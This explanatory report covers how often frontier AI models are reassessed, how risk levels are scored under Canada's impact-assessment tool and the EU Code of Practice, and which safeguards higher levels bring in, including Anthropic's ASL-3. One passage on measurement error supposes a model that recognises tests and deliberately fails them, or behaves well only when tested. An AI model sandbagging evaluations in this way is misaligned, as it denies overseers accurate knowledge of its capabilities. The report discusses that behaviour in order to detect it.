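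The exemption for an unchanged model is the most questionable, because attackers can still learn and users can still change their habits. The only protection then is the event triggers, which depend on someone noticing these changes. The exemption for a forthcoming release avoids wasted work on a model about to be replaced, but releases can be delayed or cancelled. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, and the Code sets no new deadline for a developer whose replacement model isn't released. The last exemption is stricter than it sounds, because the newer model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase it.

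### The longest safe interval

Whether the Code's six-month interval is short enough depends on how quickly the risk is rising. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses a developer that promised to test often enough to maintain a "safety buffer", but didn't explain what the buffer was or what determined how often it tested. The review recommends testing on a steady, frequent schedule, because waiting until someone notices a jump in capability may leave too little time to prepare safeguards.

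A developer can calculate how large the buffer needs to be. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 70 out of 100 on a hacking test, and its developer sets a warning threshold of 50 so that it can prepare safeguards before the score reaches 70. The buffer, *w*, is then 20 points. The score rises by *g* points a month. The developer begins an assessment every *T* months, and each assessment takes *A* months. The safeguards' lead time, from deciding they are needed to having them in operation, is *L* months.

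In the worst case, the score passes 50 just after the developer has tested it. Almost *T* months pass before the next assessment begins, *A* months before it produces a result, and *L* months before the safeguards work. The score has meanwhile risen by *g*(*T* + *A* + *L*) points, which must not exceed *w*. Rearranging gives the longest safe interval:

*T* ≤ *w*/*g* − *A* − *L*

Suppose an assessment takes one month and the safeguards take three. The first figure is realistic, since 20 working days is enough for most evaluations according to the Code, but the second is only an illustration. If the score rises by 2 points a month, it takes ten months to get from 50 to 70. The assessment and safeguards take four of these, so the developer can wait at most six months between assessments. At 4 points a month, the score reaches 70 in five months and the longest safe interval is one month, so doubling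 the speed cuts the interval to a sixth. At 5 points a month, the score reaches 70 in four months, which leaves no time beyond the assessment and safeguards, so no schedule is frequent enough.

If the other figures stay the same, the six-month rule is therefore just adequate for a capability that improves by 2 points a month and too slow for anything faster. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose by about 3 points a month between October 2025 and November 2026. A dangerous capability improving at that rate would need an assessment at least every two and two-thirds months.

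A developer in this position can lower the warning threshold, which means preparing some safeguards earlier than necessary. It can also speed up the assessment, build the safeguards in advance so that it only has to switch them on, or hold back the upgrades that are raising the score.

Without a warning threshold, the developer acts only when an assessment finds that the score has passed 70. If the score is equally likely to pass 70 at any point between two assessments, the average wait for the next assessment is *T*/2. The average delay before safeguards are in place is then *T*/2 + *A* + *L*, and the longest is *T* + *A* + *L*.

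| Months between assessments | Average delay in months | Longest delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 7 |

During the delay, people can use a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, unless the developer withdraws or restricts it. Assessing more often shortens the delay, but by less each time. Going from yearly to half-yearly assessments saves three months on average, and going from half-yearly to quarterly saves another month and a half. Even constant testing would leave a delay of four months. A developer that already tests every three months would save two months by cutting the lead time of its safeguards from three months to one, but only about three weeks by doubling the frequency of its tests.

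The most doubtful assumption in these calculations is steady growth. A new model might score 25 points more than the last one and jump from below the warning threshold to above the dangerous value. No interval between assessments can guard against such a jump, which is why the Code also requires a full assessment before release. The formula is better suited to a model whose score rises gradually through small updates, better scaffolds and more computing time. Even then growth may accelerate, so it is safer to use the fastest plausible rate than the past year's average.

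The formula also depends on the test being accurate. If scores are 10 points below the model's real ability, the real gap between the warning threshold and danger is only 10 points, and at a gain of 2 points a month the longest safe interval falls from six months to one. An error of this size is quite possible, since a larger token budget alone raised average scores on FrontierMath by slightly more than 10 points.

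The dangerous value is even harder to determine, because no one has tracked the scores of a series of models up to the point where one caused a catastrophe. In practice, the figure of 70 would be a judgement with a wide margin of error.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the developer starts work on the safeguards only after the assessment, and that the safeguards work fully once in place. Starting the assessment and the safeguards at the same time would reduce the combined four months to three and allow a seven-month interval at 2 points a month, but the developer would sometimes build a safeguard that turned out to be unnecessary.

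The Code requires most of the necessary information but not the calculation. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and justify the estimate. They must also include a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment, tests that understate what a model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer to show that its testing schedule is consistent with its own estimate.

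### How triggers fail

A trigger can be too vague to require anything. Much of Measure 7.6 depends on the word "materially", which the Code does not define. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that developers decide what counts as a material change. It found a similar gap in the California and New York laws on frontier AI, which don't specify which changes to a system require a new disclosure between periodic reports. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) also found no clear triggers for retraining a system or renewing its authorisation in the core US rules for buying military software, so officials have to piece them together from supplementary documents.

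*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes replacing such wording with measurable triggers. A developer would have to fully re-evaluate a model if a change shifted its benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly altered which requests it refuses, or gave it a new dangerous capability. If the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drifted beyond a set limit, the developer would have to update the documentation. The developer would also have to disclose, within a fixed period, any change to a component around the model, such as a filter, the system prompt or access to tools.

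Exact limits make a rule easier to enforce but easier to game. A developer could keep a model stable on the reference tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they accept this would not fully solve the problem. Someone also has to decide which behaviours matter and where to set the limits. The general duty to reassess after a material change should remain, because the most harmful change may be one that nobody thought to measure.

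Even a precise trigger can miss the combined effect of many small changes. This is a particular danger with internally used systems, which Kwon and Casper say tend to change continuously because they have no public release dates. Suppose a developer must reassess a model after any update that raises its hacking score by more than 5 points. The developer then makes ten updates that each add 2 points. No update triggers a reassessment, but together they take the model from the warning threshold of 50 to the dangerous value of 70. Srivastava's table has the same gap, since any number of patches to a non-critical part leaves the evidence untouched. Srivastava acknowledges this and recommends a limit on cumulative change.

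One such limit compares each update with the last version that received a full assessment. In the example, the third update would trigger a reassessment because the score would have risen by 6 points in total. The developer has to keep the old results and repeat comparable tests after every update. It also has to carry out more assessments, in this case three over the ten updates instead of none. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for continuous compliance, similarly requires re-evaluation after a confirmed, statistically significant departure from the certified baseline.

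An event trigger also fails if the people who should respond never hear of the event. Charnock and colleagues point out that many such events are visible only to the developer, so outside evaluators depend on the developer to report them promptly and accurately. Customers depend on the developer as well. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight published release notes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in them. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one described in the safety report.

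A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put ten successive releases behind the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. It documented them publicly, but a customer who watched only the name would have missed the changes. Abraham and Bucknall could score only what companies made public, so their results don't show how carefully the companies track changes internally.

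A customer can require notification in the contract. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* describes a White House memorandum that supports contract terms on continued testing, control of updates, and standards that a new version must meet before deployment. This suits a government department with a large budget, but a small firm usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

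Customers can also run a fixed set of tests every week and treat a change in the results as a reason to reassess. This costs little, but it reveals only changes that affect those tests, and the supplier may not allow it. Six of the nine companies had terms that restricted benchmarking or were broad enough to discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith and in the public interest.

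Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from its contents. A customer who has recorded the hash can later confirm that the version is identical to the one they tested. A new hash shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters, so someone still has to test the new version.

Warning thresholds can also produce too many alarms. If a developer checks 50 indicators every day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get one about every two days, or more than 180 a year. Staff who investigate dozens of false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously, just as nurses may start to ignore a sepsis model whose alerts are usually wrong.

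*ARC-2* would respond to moderate signs of drift with more frequent monitoring, a narrower scope of operation or more human oversight before anyone considers a stronger response. An extreme value on a single measure would immediately lead to a narrower scope and a mandatory re-evaluation. The thresholds need calibrating for each type of system and setting, which takes data that a new system won't have. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating alarm thresholds at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, with people reviewing the most serious alerts. Srivastava would treat an overloaded review team as a problem to escalate in its own right, because signals aren't really being monitored if nobody reviews them.

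Reducing the number of alarms uses up time the developer may need. In the hacking example, raising the warning threshold from 50 to 55 would prevent some false alarms, but with scores rising 2 points a month, it would shorten the longest safe interval from six months to three and a half. Waiting two weeks for a second reading to confirm each alarm would shorten the interval by another half month. If the developer recalibrates the alarm every quarter by resetting what counts as normal, a system that gets slightly worse each time will always look normal. The developer should adjust the alarm's sensitivity if necessary, but keep comparing the system with the version it last fully assessed.

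## How an assessment is turned into a risk level

Canada's directive and the EU Code of Practice both attach safeguards to risk levels, so after each reassessment an assessor has to turn the findings into a level. They can add up points from a questionnaire, compare a test score with a threshold, or make a judgement and express it in words or as a probability. The Canadian government uses points and publishes the arithmetic, which makes its method the easiest to check.

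### Canada's scoring questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department answers the risk questions first, and the points for its answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating and who the clients are | 10 | 22 |
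| System, including its capabilities and who developed it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm, including whether its outputs can be explained | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment, and whether it is reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data, including personal information and bias | 16 | 55 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 10 points for consultations and up to 65 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department deducts 15% from its raw score only if it earns at least 60 of these 75 points (80%). It then divides the resulting score by 169 to get a percentage. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% to 100%. Because the bands use whole percentages, a score of 85 or 86 points (50.3% or 50.9%) falls between Levels II and III, and the secretariat doesn't explain how to round it.

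The percentage is a share of the available points, not a probability of harm. According to *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024), the secretariat decides how many points a question is worth by judging its significance relative to the others. These judgements allow data to contribute more points than impact. A system with the maximum score for both its type of decision and its impact, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 35.5%. That would put it at Level II, which the secretariat defines as "moderate impact". A rule that any severe and irreversible effect sets a minimum level, whatever the total, would prevent this.

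Fixed weights also account poorly for context. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, gives the example of video surveillance, whose effect on people's rights depends on whether the cameras are on a high-crime street, in a school or at a national border. Mantelero accepts that questionnaires are useful for identifying risks but argues against reducing an assessment to a questionnaire. Written explanations can supply some of the missing context, but *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's system for sorting visa applications, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in that system's assessment asked for a long answer.

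A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, when it checks that the first answers describe what it built. After that, it must review, approve and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. Under the older rules, such changes were the only trigger. The secretariat sets no fixed interval but suggests more frequent reviews if the volume of service is high, the system affects many clients, its environment changes rapidly, or it is at Level III or IV.

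### A benefits system near the boundary

Suppose a department uses software to help decide housing benefit claims. The software's raw score is 84 out of 169, or 49.7%, which is Level II. The department then extends the software to disability benefits, which means taking data from several sources and connecting to another computer system. In recent published assessments, each of these two features added 4 points. With the same weights, the raw score rises to 92, or 54.4%, and the system moves to Level III.

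If the department has at least 60 mitigation points, however, it can deduct 15% from the raw score. The score falls to 78.2, or 46.3%, and the system stays at Level II. With 59 mitigation points it would be at Level III, so a one-point answer can decide the level. The deduction keeps a system at Level II instead of Level III for any raw score from 87 to 99.

Lowering the level in this way is partly circular, because the safeguards help determine the level that is supposed to determine which safeguards a system needs. The department could avoid Level III's requirement for a human to make the final decision by earning enough points for consultations, audit logs and privacy paperwork. Those measures are worth having, but logging wrong refusals doesn't prevent them. The deduction is also the same whichever safeguards earn the points, and the secretariat gives no reason for choosing 80% or 15%.

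At the design stage, a department can earn the deduction with safeguards that don't exist yet. The secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has two versions of many mitigation questions, "Will you" for a system in design and "Have you" for one being implemented. In Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of pay cases, the project was still in design and earned 38 mitigation points, mostly from yes answers to "Will you" questions. It needed 36.8 of the 46 points then available. An earlier version of the assessment had 37 points and only just qualified.

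The deduction cut the assistant's score from 54 to 46, but it would have been at Level II either way. More worryingly, a total of 80% doesn't guarantee any particular safeguard. The department qualified for the deduction even though it had no plans to let people challenge a decision or to remove identifying details from personal data.

One argument for giving some credit for safeguards is that a department would otherwise have less reason to do more than the minimum. The second assessment, before production, should also reveal whether promised safeguards are missing, though the same department carries it out. A better approach would be to publish the risk level before and after the deduction, base the minimum safeguards on the level before it, and give credit only for safeguards that someone has tested in operation. The secretariat already accepts part of this reasoning, since implementing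 the safeguards required at a given level doesn't change the level, and only a new assessment can.

The instruction to select the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown is harder to defend. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no points for safeguards it can't confirm, but it means that unknown risks are scored as if they were low. Suppose the benefits department bought its software and can't find out whether it combines data from several sources or connects to other systems. The department would answer no to both questions, and its score would drop from 92 to 84, returning the system to Level II only because the department knew less about it.

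The 2025 text improves on this for a few questions. A department can answer "unsure" when asked whether its training data is representative or biased, but then has to explain why. For the remaining questions, the department could calculate the score twice, once with the lowest plausible answers and once with the highest. If the two scores fall on different sides of a boundary, as 84 and 92 do, the higher level should apply until someone finds the answer.

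### Scores under a changing questionnaire

A system's risk level can also change because the government has rewritten the questionnaire. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions worth 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth 46. A risk score of 54 was 43% of the maximum in that version and is 32% in the current one. The new questions would probably add some points to an old system's score, but nobody can tell how many without answering them.

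Employment and Social Development Canada reached different risk levels for two nearly identical uses under different versions of the questionnaire. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for version 0.9.1 covers a model that sorts old unemployment benefit claims by whether a recalculation would change the payment. The model scored 27 points, at Level II. Under version 0.10.0, the department gave the later project 30 points but placed it at Level I, which removed the requirement for outside peer review.

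The level probably fell because the maximum score rose. Thirty points out of 126 is 23.8%, which is within Level I. If the older version used the same bands, 27 points could exceed 25% only if the maximum was below 108, and 30 points would then also have been too high for Level I. The department's answers changed too. It said the first project was in an area of intense public scrutiny, which added 3 points, but said the second was not. The second project connected to other computer systems, which added 4 points. Some of these changes may reflect real differences between the projects, but the lower level is not evidence that the second was safer.

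When the questionnaire changes, a department could answer both the old and new versions once to keep results comparable. If the old version still gives Level II and the new one gives Level I, the difference comes from the change in the questionnaire. A second team could also answer the more subjective questions independently to show how far the score depends on who fills in the form.

### Capability tiers and the safety margin

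The EU Code bases risk levels mainly on what a model can do. Under Measure 4.1, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a developer defines measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each risk. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also refer to its tendencies or to risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Otherwise, a model in the top tier could become much more dangerous without its level changing.

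To place a model in a tier, a developer needs a test result, such as the model completing half of a set of hacking tasks, and an argument that this score corresponds to a particular level of danger in the world. The argument is usually the weaker part. The Code requires developers to justify how their tiers keep the risk acceptable, but each developer defines its own tiers, so one company's second tier may mean something quite different from another's. A single developer's results are comparable over time as long as the tasks, tools, computing budget and scoring stay the same and the tasks haven't leaked into the training data.

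The developer must also apply a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's examples of what the margin should allow for include later gains in capability, tests that understate capability, safeguards that fail, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. For instance, a developer that finds its earlier tests understated its models' abilities by an average of 6 points has good reason to add a margin of at least 6 points.

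The Code doesn't give a formula, but a developer can turn some of these allowances into numbers. Suppose again that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70 on a hacking test. The developer expects the score to rise by 8 points before the next assessment and believes the test may understate the model's ability by 10. It should then treat a measured score of 52 as a 70. Adding the allowances makes sense because both errors go in the same direction. Doubts about the safeguards are harder to express in points, because a failed filter doesn't change the test score. The developer might instead ask whether the risk would still be acceptable if its best safeguard stopped working.

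### Words, probability and severity

Measure 3.4 of the Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm but lets them choose the form of the estimate. A developer may use a word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or ranges in percentages and euros. Anthropic uses words in its risk reports.

A word such as "low" can summarise very different kinds of evidence, which is useful when no count of past harms exists. But "low" in one report can mean a higher probability than it did in a report two years earlier, and readers won't notice because the word is the same. To prevent this, the assessor has to define each word and either keep the definition or explain any change to it.

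Numbers make disagreement easier to see. Two experts might both call a disaster "unlikely" when one puts its annual probability at 1% and the other at 5%. If they also put the damage anywhere between €100 million and €1 billion, the expected annual loss ranges from €1 million to €50 million. Numbers can also make experts seem to know more than they do, particularly about catastrophes that have never happened.

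For decision systems, a department can often count errors and losses. In its first assessment of the unemployment benefit model, Employment and Social Development Canada estimated that about 10% of recalculations would change a payment, and reported that the model identified claims needing no change with 90% accuracy. A rule that marked every claim "no change" would do at least as well. The department estimated that a person wrongly denied an increase would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900, and it rated the economic impact as "little to no impact".

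This may fairly describe the effect on most individuals, but the total losses could be considerable. If one in ten claims closed as "no change" was wrong, and every error was an underpayment, claimants would lose about $9 million for every 100,000 claims closed this way. The real figure would be lower, since some errors are overpayments. The 2025 questionnaire asks what proportion of clients a system will cover but not the number, so a small programme and a very large one can get the same score.

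| How the level is expressed | Evidence needed | Comparable over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Accurate answers, with documents to support them | Yes, if the questions and weights stay the same |
| Capability tier | Test results and an argument linking them to harm | Yes, if the test conditions stay the same |
| Words | Any relevant evidence, weighed by judgement | Only with stable definitions |
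| Probability and severity | Counts of past harm, or expert estimates if there are none | Fairly well for counts, poorly for estimates |

### Measurement error near a threshold

A precise threshold doesn't make the measurement precise. Suppose a developer draws 40 tasks at random from a large pool and places a model in a higher tier if it passes at least 50% of them. The model's true pass rate, which it would achieve over the whole pool, is 55%. It belongs in the higher tier but will miss it if it passes 19 tasks or fewer. If each task is an independent trial, the probability of this is:

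P(*X* ≤ 19) = Σ C(40, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(40 − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 19, = 0.213

Here C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from 40. The developer will therefore underrate the model about one time in five through luck alone. If the rule required the model to pass more than 50% of tasks instead of at least 50%, exactly 20 passes would no longer be enough, and the chance of underrating it would rise to 32%.

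Repeating the test can make this better or worse, depending on how the developer uses the results. If it runs three tests with fresh tasks and reports only the most favourable one, the chance that at least one falls below the line is 51%. If it pools all 120 tasks, the chance of falling below the line drops to about 12%. The developer should therefore decide how many tests to run before it sees any results, and report them all. Running the same 40 tasks again helps less, because they may happen to include too many that are hard for this model.

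Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A model with a true pass rate of 45% belongs below the line but has a 32% chance of reaching it on any one test. If the developer tests the model four times a year with fresh tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 78%, even if the model doesn't change.

A safety margin can allow for this kind of error. To catch at least 95% of models with a true pass rate of 50%, the developer would have to place a model in the higher tier once it passes 15 of the 40 tasks, or 37.5%. But a model with a true rate of only 40% would also reach that line about 68% of the time, triggering safeguards it doesn't need. With 400 tasks, the developer could set the line at 46% and still miss fewer than 5% of models whose true rate is 50%. A larger test therefore reduces both unnecessary safeguards and the number of dangerous models missed.

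More tasks don't help if the test fails to draw out the model's full ability. Suppose the model could pass 55% of tasks with better tools or a larger token budget, but its true pass rate under the test conditions is 45%. It will score below 50% about 68% of the time on 40 tasks, and about 97% of the time on 400. The larger test gives a more precise estimate of the 45% rate, not of the 55% the model could reach. The remedy is to improve the test conditions and to widen the safety margin by the gain that similar improvements have produced before.

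A model that recognises a test creates a similar problem. If it could pass 55% of the tasks but recognises 30% of them as tests and deliberately fails those, its measured pass rate will be about 38.5%. In a test of behaviour rather than ability, a model might act well only because it recognises the test. Repeating either kind of test will reproduce the error, so consistent results don't show that the score is accurate. An assessor can compare results from obvious and disguised tests, or compare test results with behaviour in ordinary use. A large difference is a reason not to rely on the score.

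Under the Code, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safety measures. Models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed are exempt from this requirement. Testing the version with the fewest safety measures makes it easier to tell whether a model can't do a task or merely refuses to. The written reasoning may show that a model is treating a task as a possible test, although the absence of such signs wouldn't prove that it isn't.

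### When a level should change

A risk level should change when the system or its circumstances have changed enough to alter the risk, or when better evidence shows that the old level was wrong. The benefits department changed its system when it extended the software to disability claims. It doesn't need a statistical test to detect this change, because it knows it widened the software's scope. The secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after significant modifications, to show whether the department has to meet new requirements.

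A new questionnaire or a chance test result alone should not change the risk level. If the score changes because the assessor revised the scale, the assessment should show the old and new scores side by side. If the change is small enough to be due to chance, the developer should retest with more tasks. If the uncertain result falls in the higher risk level, that level should apply until the retest is complete.

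The threshold for raising the risk level should depend on how much harm each possible error would do. Suppose applying unnecessary safeguards would cause a loss *C*, and missing a dangerous model would cause expected harm *H*. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, raising the level is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* is 19 times *C*, a probability above 5% is enough.

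This supports a low threshold, but not different thresholds for raising and lowering a level, since the same trade-off applies in both directions. There are other reasons for a stricter test when lowering a level. Assessors often have a stake in a low result and can keep testing until they get one. Safeguards also take time to rebuild, so a level that falls in March and rises again in June could leave a system unprotected for months. And a model whose weights haven't changed is unlikely to have lost an ability it showed earlier, so a lower score may only mean that the later test was worse at drawing that ability out.

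The developer in the example could raise the level after one score of 15 or more out of 40, but lower it only after two successive scores below 15 on fresh tasks. A model with a true pass rate of 50% would have a 4% chance of scoring below 15 on any one test, and about a 0.2% chance of doing so twice in a row. The developer should also have to explain why the risk has fallen, for example by showing that it has removed a tool or found a fault in the earlier test. Without an explanation, two low scores might only show that the model has learned to recognise the tasks.

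The equivalent for decision systems is to raise the level as soon as the scope widens and lower it only once a change that reduces the risk is in place. The benefits department would move to Level III at 92 points, even if it planned enough safeguards to earn the deduction. It could return to Level II immediately if it dropped the extension to disability claims, because anyone can verify that the extension is gone.

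A stricter test for lowering a level can keep unneeded safeguards in place, which can delay benefits or block legitimate research. Assessors may also hesitate to raise a level if they expect it to be hard to lower again. An organisation can reduce these problems by stating in advance what evidence would justify a lower level, and by setting a date for the next test whenever it raises one.

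## How a higher risk level brings in stronger safeguards

Raising a system's risk level protects people only if someone then adds safeguards or restricts the system. An organisation therefore needs to decide in advance which safeguards each level requires, who must put them in place, how soon, what happens to the system in the meantime, and when the safeguards can be removed.

### What a working link needs

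Naming the safeguards in advance makes it harder to argue later that the existing ones are good enough. It also lets staff start building them early. The wording has to be specific enough for anyone to check, such as "a case officer approves every refusal" rather than "stronger oversight", which can mean almost anything.

One named person should have the duty to act and the power to switch the system off. If a committee shares the duty, each member can wait for the others to act. The deadline for each safeguard should reflect how long it takes to put in place, since a department can post a notice on its website in a day but may need months to hire and train case officers.

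During those months the risk is already higher but only the old safeguards are in place, so the organisation needs an interim rule. Suppose the benefits department discovers that its software, which decides 60,000 claims a year, belongs at Level III, where a person must make every final decision. At ten minutes a claim, this would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time staff the department doesn't have. Switching the software off would leave claimants without money. But officers could start by reviewing only the refusals, because a wrong refusal usually does a claimant more immediate harm than a wrong approval. If the software refuses 30% of claims, this would take 3,000 hours a year, or about two full-time staff.

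A developer with no rule for removing safeguards will either keep them forever or drop them when someone finds them inconvenient. Evidence that a safeguard is no longer needed can also be misleading. If a developer adds a filter and sees little misuse for a year, that could mean the filter is unnecessary or that it is working. To find out which, the developer has to test the model in a closed environment with the filter off.

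### Canada's safeguards by level

Canada amended its directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The table follows the government's 2024 draft of those amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, except for the rows on outside review and continuity plans, which follow the government's current *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The final directive numbers its sections differently from the draft, so other details may have changed too.

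| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | How to use and explain the system | How to use and explain the system | Recurring, and covers technical aspects | Recurring, and covers technical aspects |
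| Continuity and contingency plans | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The biggest difference between Levels II and III is that at Level III a person has to make each decision, after reviewing the benefits software's recommendation for accuracy and appropriateness. At Level II, the software could refuse a claim by itself, although staff would check its quality and could override it.

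The department must also prepare for the system's failure, and its notices must direct clients to a published explanation of how the system works. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive required training courses from Level III and only documentation at Level II. The draft includes training at every level but makes it recurring and more technical from Level III. Approval moves from the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme to the deputy head, the most senior official in the department.

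Moving from Level II to Level III doesn't add outside reviewers or expand what the department must tell someone whose claim it refuses, because Level II already requires a personal explanation of the reasons. At Level IV, at least two experts must write independent reports, and the decision to operate the system passes from the department to the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

The outside reviewer provides some protection against a risk level that is set too low. According to the peer review guide, the reviewer should check the questionnaire answers first and not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review, so this safeguard itself takes considerable time to put in place.

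The directive clearly sets out the safeguards and makes an assistant deputy minister or another named official responsible for applying them. It is less clear about timing. Peer review and approval must come before a system goes into production, which works well for a new system. A department that significantly modifies a system must verify that the new version complies, and can keep running the old version until it does. But neither the 2023 text nor the draft gives a deadline or an interim rule for a system that moves up a level while already in use, for example because someone finds a mistake in the questionnaire. The department has to apply the Level III requirements, but it is unclear how long it may keep refusing claims automatically while it hires staff.

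### Measure 4.2 of the EU Code

The EU Code has a much clearer interim rule. Under Measure 4.2, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a developer may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. "Proceed" covers developing the model, using it and putting it on the market, so a developer might have to stop training a model it has never released.

The measure also applies if the risks will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. In the hacking example, the developer's safety margin meant it should treat a measured score of 52 as the dangerous value. If the model scores 50 and gains 2 points a month, it will reach 52 in a month, so the developer can't wait for the next scheduled test before responding.

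The developer must first keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". Withholding the model is the simplest option, which OpenAI chose when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A restriction might limit the model to vetted customers or forbid certain uses in the licence. Withdrawal generally means ending further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. The developer must then add safeguards, which may include filters, training the model to refuse certain requests, and better protection against theft. It must repeat the full assessment before it proceeds.

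This last step is easy to get wrong. A filter doesn't change the hacking score, so the new assessment has to check whether attackers can get past the filter, which takes different tests and often different people. The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough against attacks, including attempts to remove them by further training. If the testers get past the safeguards, the developer has to revise them and repeat the assessment.

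The Code is less demanding about which safeguards a developer must use. The developer's safety framework must describe what each risk tier would require, but only at a high level, and the developer judges what is "necessary" and "appropriate". A developer that wants to keep selling a profitable model has wide discretion to argue that a small restriction is enough, though it must justify its conclusion to the AI Office.

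### Models whose weights are public

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model only if it controls access to it. OpenAI could quickly withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update because the model ran on computers the company controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, run it without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can't recall those copies, even if it takes down the download page.

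When a developer publishes a model's weights, all the safeguards have to work on the day of release, and the safety margin has to cover the years afterwards. Suppose the model becomes dangerous at a hacking score of 70, the test understates its ability by 10 points, and better scaffolds and more computing time add half a point a month. A developer that keeps control of the weights, assesses every six months, and needs four months for an assessment and new safeguards has to allow for 5 points of growth, so it can release the model at a measured score of up to 55. A developer that publishes the weights and expects people to use them for five years has to allow for 30 points, which lowers the limit to 30. Growth may slow well before the five years are up, but if it doesn't, the developer can't correct the decision.

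The Code suggests giving access in stages, for instance by not publishing the weights at first. The developer can then watch how people use the model while it can still respond. If it discovers a danger after publishing the weights, it can hold back the next model and offer tools that help others defend themselves, but neither measure removes the model already in circulation.

Publishing weights also affects other companies. A model is exempt from the Code's security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model with public weights. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it means that one developer's release can lower the security that others have to maintain. For a developer, the theft of a model has much the same effect as publishing it, because the thief can use the model without its filters, so all the other safeguards depend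 on good security.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic (2023) introduced a Responsible Scaling Policy under which certain dangerous capabilities triggered a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company ran all its models under ASL-2 until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

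Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2 but had improved at some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not shown that they were necessary.

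Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tests, including tasks on acquiring viruses, and some outside testers thought its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. The policy required the higher level if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under ASL-2 because its improvements were more modest.

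The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic also added slower but more accurate monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who reported ways around the classifiers, and a procedure for closing such gaps within days or weeks. To protect the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the secure computers. Because the weights are so large, stealing them under this limit would take a long time and might trigger an alarm.

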